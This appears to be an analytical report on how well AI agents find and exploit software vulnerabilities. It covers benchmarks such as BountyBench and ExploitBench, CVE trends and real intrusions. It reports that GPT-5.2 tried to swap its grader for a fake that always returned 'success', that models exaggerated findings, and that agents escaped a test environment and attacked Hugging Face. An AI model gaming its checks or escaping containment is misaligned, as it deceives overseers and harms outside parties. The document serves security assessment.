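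Heelan cautions that success against QuickJS doesn't prove that the same agents could attack a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler. He also notes that the agents used known gaps in the defences rather than inventing new ways to defeat them, although the way GPT-5.2 combined its steps in the hardest scenario was new to him. He suspects that some professionals know this combination and haven't written it down.

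The second caveat matters less to defenders than it may seem, because human exploit writers normally rely on the same gaps. Defences that protect software mainly by making an attacker's work long and tedious lose much of their value if an agent can do that work for $30. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, goes further and calls such defences useless against agents that can keep improving an exploit on their own. Heelan's results don't show this, because all his exploits start from a single flaw, which he describes as powerful for an attacker. The same defences might still stop an agent that starts from a weaker flaw.

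### Heelan's argument about industrialised exploitation

Heelan expects exploit writing to become "industrialised", meaning that a group's output will depend on how many tokens it can afford rather than how many hackers it employs. He thinks this can happen to any task where an agent can search for solutions without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check them.

Exploit writing meets the second condition unusually well. An exploit makes a program do something it normally can't, so a checker can run the exploit and see whether that happens, without reading the agent's explanation. For example, if a program that normally can't open a command prompt opens one, the exploit works. Thomas Ptacek, another security researcher, reached a similar view, and Willison (2026) quotes him in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* as saying that no problem could suit an agent better than exploitation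 research.

The checker still has to be hard to fool. One of Heelan's scenarios included a rule about how the exploit was written, and his checker used Opus 4.5 to judge whether the code complied. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that called Opus 4.5 with a fake that always returned "success". The LessWrong post reports similar trouble with agents searching for flaws. Every leading model its author tried eventually exaggerated its findings, so he kept the grading outside the agents' reach. Testing what a program does seems safer than relying on a model's judgment.

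A good checker makes it easier to try again, but it doesn't make success likely. If an agent has a 10% chance per run, 29 runs give it a 95% chance of at least one exploit. If it lacks some necessary skill, its chance may be close to zero, and more runs will mostly add cost. Something similar happened with Kimi-K2.5 on CVE-Bench, where it did little better with 16 attempts than with one when it had no descriptions of the flaws. Heelan accepts that a model needs a certain basic ability before more tokens help. He believes that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had it for QuickJS, since he could keep solving harder scenarios by spending more, and he ran out of budget before he reached the limit of the models' abilities.

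His argument about larger programs was a forecast. He asked AI companies to use billions of tokens attacking targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits they got, even if it was zero. Heelan had posted no follow-up on his blog by August 2026. However, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that in October the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a working attack on Chrome from three flaws in six days. That result makes his first caveat look less reassuring than it did in January.

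Attackers can also write exploits offline. Anyone with a copy of a program can attack it on their own computer as often as they like, and its users see nothing until the attacker has a working exploit. This is less useful against a company's private web service, which outsiders can't copy, or against a machine that runs a different version of the program. One of Heelan's scenarios required an exploit that would also work on other versions, and Opus 4.5 failed that scenario ten times.

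Heelan is more cautious about the rest of an intrusion. Once inside a network, an attacker has to explore it, keep access and remove data without being noticed, and a single mistake can get the attacker thrown out. An agent can't practise all this on a copy of the network. Heelan suggests a warning sign: whether companies automate the work of the engineers who keep large online services running, who can also do irreparable damage with one wrong command. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated these jobs. If companies start to do so with general-purpose models, he argues, the same models could probably handle much of an intrusion.

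## Later benchmarks and public records

Heelan tested discovery on one program and exploitation on another, with different models, so his results don't show which ability was more advanced. Comparing the two requires testing the same agents on both tasks with the same software.

### Finding, exploiting and fixing the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. Organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, the agent receives the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, it also receives details of one flaw and must exploit it. In Patch, it receives similar details and must fix the code.

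Agents had up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, running o3, did best on Detect, succeeding in 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%). It scored 47.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. The highest Exploit score was 67.5%, from a simpler agent that the researchers built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Detect also requires an exploit, so the 12.5% understates how often the agent found a flaw. If it could exploit the flaws it found as often as the flaws it was told about, it found the right one in about 26% of the tasks (12.5 / 47.5). If the flaws it found were also easier to exploit, the true share is between 12.5% and 26%. Finding the flaw was a serious obstacle for this agent, unlike on CVE-Bench, where any route into the site counted and a description of the flaw barely helped.

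The grading may have missed some discoveries. In Detect, an exploit counts if it works on the current version but fails on a version in which the developers have fixed one of the known flaws, or if it does obvious damage, such as taking the server down. An agent that exploited an unreported flaw without doing obvious damage would therefore score nothing, because its exploit would work on the patched versions too.

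The Patch scores are probably too high, because a fix passes if one known exploit stops working and the software still passes its tests. The scores also depend heavily on the tools around the model. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed 87.5% of the flaws, while the researchers' own agents, one of which used the same model, fixed only 35% to 60%. I therefore put little weight on the finding that some agents were better at defence than attack. The large gap between Detect and Exploit is more informative, but all these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

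### How far an exploit gets

Heelan had warned that success against the small QuickJS interpreter might not carry over to a browser. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with all of V8's standard defences left on.

Most earlier tests had a single criterion for success, often a crash. A crash proves only that someone can trigger the flaw, and an attacker needs much more to take over a machine. Lee and Brumley therefore graded 16 separate capabilities in five tiers. The agent first has to reach the faulty code, then trigger the flaw. Next it has to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a flaw in the engine from endangering the rest of the browser. It then has to extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally take over the program and run code of its choice. A program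 checks each capability, with no language model acting as judge.

Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one run of the main test.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
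| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview was not publicly available at the time. If triggering a flaw counts as a pass, it looks about one and a half times as good as Opus 4.7. But Mythos Preview succeeded in running its own code 18 times, while Opus 4.7 never did. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw, but only when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex CLI instead of their own agent.

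ExploitBench is a one-day benchmark that measures exploitation rather than discovery, because each agent receives the patch, which shows the lines that the developers changed. Nearly every model therefore reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw. Some patches also include a test that triggers the flaw.

Mythos Preview's runs in the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited, including the cost of its failures. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits such an exploit against the current version of V8. But an exploit that succeeds in the benchmark is still far from a usable attack. An exploit for V8 alone gives an attacker something like control of one browser tab, and Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the exploits would work on other versions or escape detection.

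The models may have read about these flaws in training. The grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit with copied addresses fails, and it rejected 429 submissions with fixed addresses. A model could still remember the general method. In at least one case, however, Mythos Preview used a plan it probably hadn't read about. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he and another expert had privately considered the plan and dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes the model, but Lee doesn't.

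### Newer models and fresher flaws

By September 2026, the strongest model had reached the maximum score on the original 41 flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5, without defining the percentage. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's public results, uses the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved. A model can score well on that measure by getting partway on most flaws, so GPT-5.6 Sol may not have fully exploited 78.5% of them. Astra's 100% means that it ran its own code on all 41, whether the percentage is that average or the share of flaws fully exploited.

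OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, built because old flaws might have appeared in the training data. It used 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra achieved code execution in 39.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on its work. Sol's higher score also bears on Lee and Brumley's argument that weaker reasoning, not the 300-turn limit, held back the public models. Their evidence was that failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. Their conclusion was reasonable for the models they tested, but limits clearly held Sol back.

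The new test also required attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all, so the fall from 100% to 39% cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. Astra's lead over Sol is stronger evidence of a difference in ability, because both models were tested on the same fresh flaws. Although the test was meant to measure exploitation, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during it, which is some of the better evidence that models can discover vulnerabilities.

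Other tests require models to both find and exploit a flaw. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 smart contracts, programs that manage cryptocurrency, which real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models had to steal the funds from each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts. However, the experimenters knew that each contract contained an exploitable flaw, while someone searching ordinary software doesn't know whether there is one to find.

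Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some tasks require finding a new flaw, and others involve a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category. The gains are large, but the scores don't show how much came from better searching and how much from better attacks.

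### Grading the published evidence

In the NIST-led review, Lbath and colleagues collected reports of what AI systems had done to real software, whereas benchmarks use prepared targets. They gathered about 53,000 sources, had AI agents read and score the relevant ones, and checked the resulting timeline themselves.

Autonomy is graded from 0 to 5 by how much work a human still does. At level 3, an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At level 4, the agent completes the task on a given target without help. At level 5, it also chooses its targets and works across many of them. Correctness is the share of an agent's results that hold up when a maintainer or another outside party checks them. A level counts only if most results are correct, and "expert" means that about nine in ten are correct, unless someone has published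 a rate for human experts.

On this scale, agents first found and validated flaws at level 4 in mid-2025, and reached expert correctness that August. Their patches reached level 4 in October 2025 and expert correctness in September 2026. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was finding flaws in code that experts had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, whereas Heelan got one good report in about 50.

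This evidence has two gaps. The correctness score covers only the flaws an agent reports, so an agent that reports three real flaws and misses a thousand others gets a perfect score. The review also counts exploits under "validation", along with simpler proofs that a flaw is real. An agent that can only crash V8 may therefore receive the same grade as one that can take it over, although ExploitBench found a very large difference between them.

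The scoring also involved some judgment. When two authors scored 16 categories themselves, they agreed with the AI agents on the autonomy level in only 10. They then wrote clearer rules and had the agents rescore everything, and agreement rose to 15 of 16. The broad order of events is probably reliable, but I'm less confident about the exact month in which a level was reached.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached level 4 in discovery and validation about ten months after the first system of any kind, and expert correctness after about 14 months. On twelve security benchmarks, the typical delay was about eight months. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts on browser-engine flaws, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, which had reached selected partners only four months earlier.

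Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Keeping the strongest models restricted gives defenders some months to prepare, but this helps only if they fix vulnerabilities in that time.

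### More flaws, but no faster attacks so far

If agents can find this many flaws, more should appear in public records, and the number has risen suddenly. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

It is much less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2,290 records from 2026 name an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 from 2025, and the difference makes up about 4% of the increase. The true share must be higher, since most records don't name any tool and 57% don't name a finder. Six organizations that issue CVE records account for two-thirds of the rise, so changes in how a few of them work could explain much of it.

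Still, AI is a plausible main cause. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, a ratio that had never exceeded 1.3 in previous years. Third parties issued 1.6 times as many. This difference is what one would expect if better vulnerability discovery most helped people who have the source code and can fix it.

Serious flaws at least ten years old also appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in late 2026 as in 2025. Years of human searching had therefore left many vulnerabilities unfound, which suggests they are dense rather than sparse. The supply could still run out, since the count would also rise early in a successful clean-up. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could date only 2% to 3% of the flaws.

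Meanwhile, the usual time from report to fix hardly changed. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This evidence is limited. The program gives vendors 120 days, which probably keeps the median just below that. The figure also leaves out flaws that remain unfixed, and none of the sampled reports credits an AI system. Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports did credit an AI system, less time than it took for other outside reports.

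The bigger problem is that many reports never lead to a fix. When finders sent large batches to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26%. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly, and 165 (5%) had led to fixes. Of another 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first, 464 (25%) had led to fixes. Google's Big Sleep project, which sends a small number of selected reports, had 82 of 87 fixed. Large numbers of reports make a maintainer's job harder, but as with OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, the way people send reports can't explain the whole gap. Some of the unfixed reports are also recent.

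The time from disclosure to attack didn't noticeably change either. Lbath and colleagues measured this using the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

A median that low has little room to fall. It also wouldn't change if attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the same speed. The 2026 figure covers only flaws published by mid-July, before the release of GLM-5.3 or GPT-6 Astra. It's good evidence that Mythos Preview's arrival in April didn't cause an immediate rush of faster attacks, but it's weak evidence about the autumn.

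Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the records. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use these systems widely, or may use them in ways that the catalogues don't record. The records aren't enough to tell which is right, and both could be partly true. I find the second easier to believe, given how many bulk reports remain unfixed.

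### Attacks outside the laboratory

The abilities that models have shown in demonstrations go well beyond what attack records show. Mythos Preview turned public browser patches into exploits within hours, and GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Verizon found that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, so an attacker with such a model would have many unpatched machines to target.

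Agents have also caused at least one serious accident. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over days to weeks, without human direction, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face and the AI evaluation group METR independently confirmed this. The incident is evidence that an agent can use flaws it discovers to break into real systems, which no benchmark score could establish.

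Lbath and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, Google and the company Gambit Security of deliberate attacks using AI agents. Gambit describes break-ins at hundreds of online retailers, at a cost of $25 per target. These cases show that automated attacks happen outside laboratories, but not how common they are. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

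Estimating how often AI agents carry out attacks requires knowing how many intrusions investigators examined and how reliably they could recognise an agent's work. If they examined 1,000 intrusions at random and found one automated attack, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.6%, even assuming they missed none. In practice they probably miss many, because an exploit written by an agent can look just like one written by a person. An AI company can sometimes spot misuse in its own customers' activity, but it cannot see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on his own computers.
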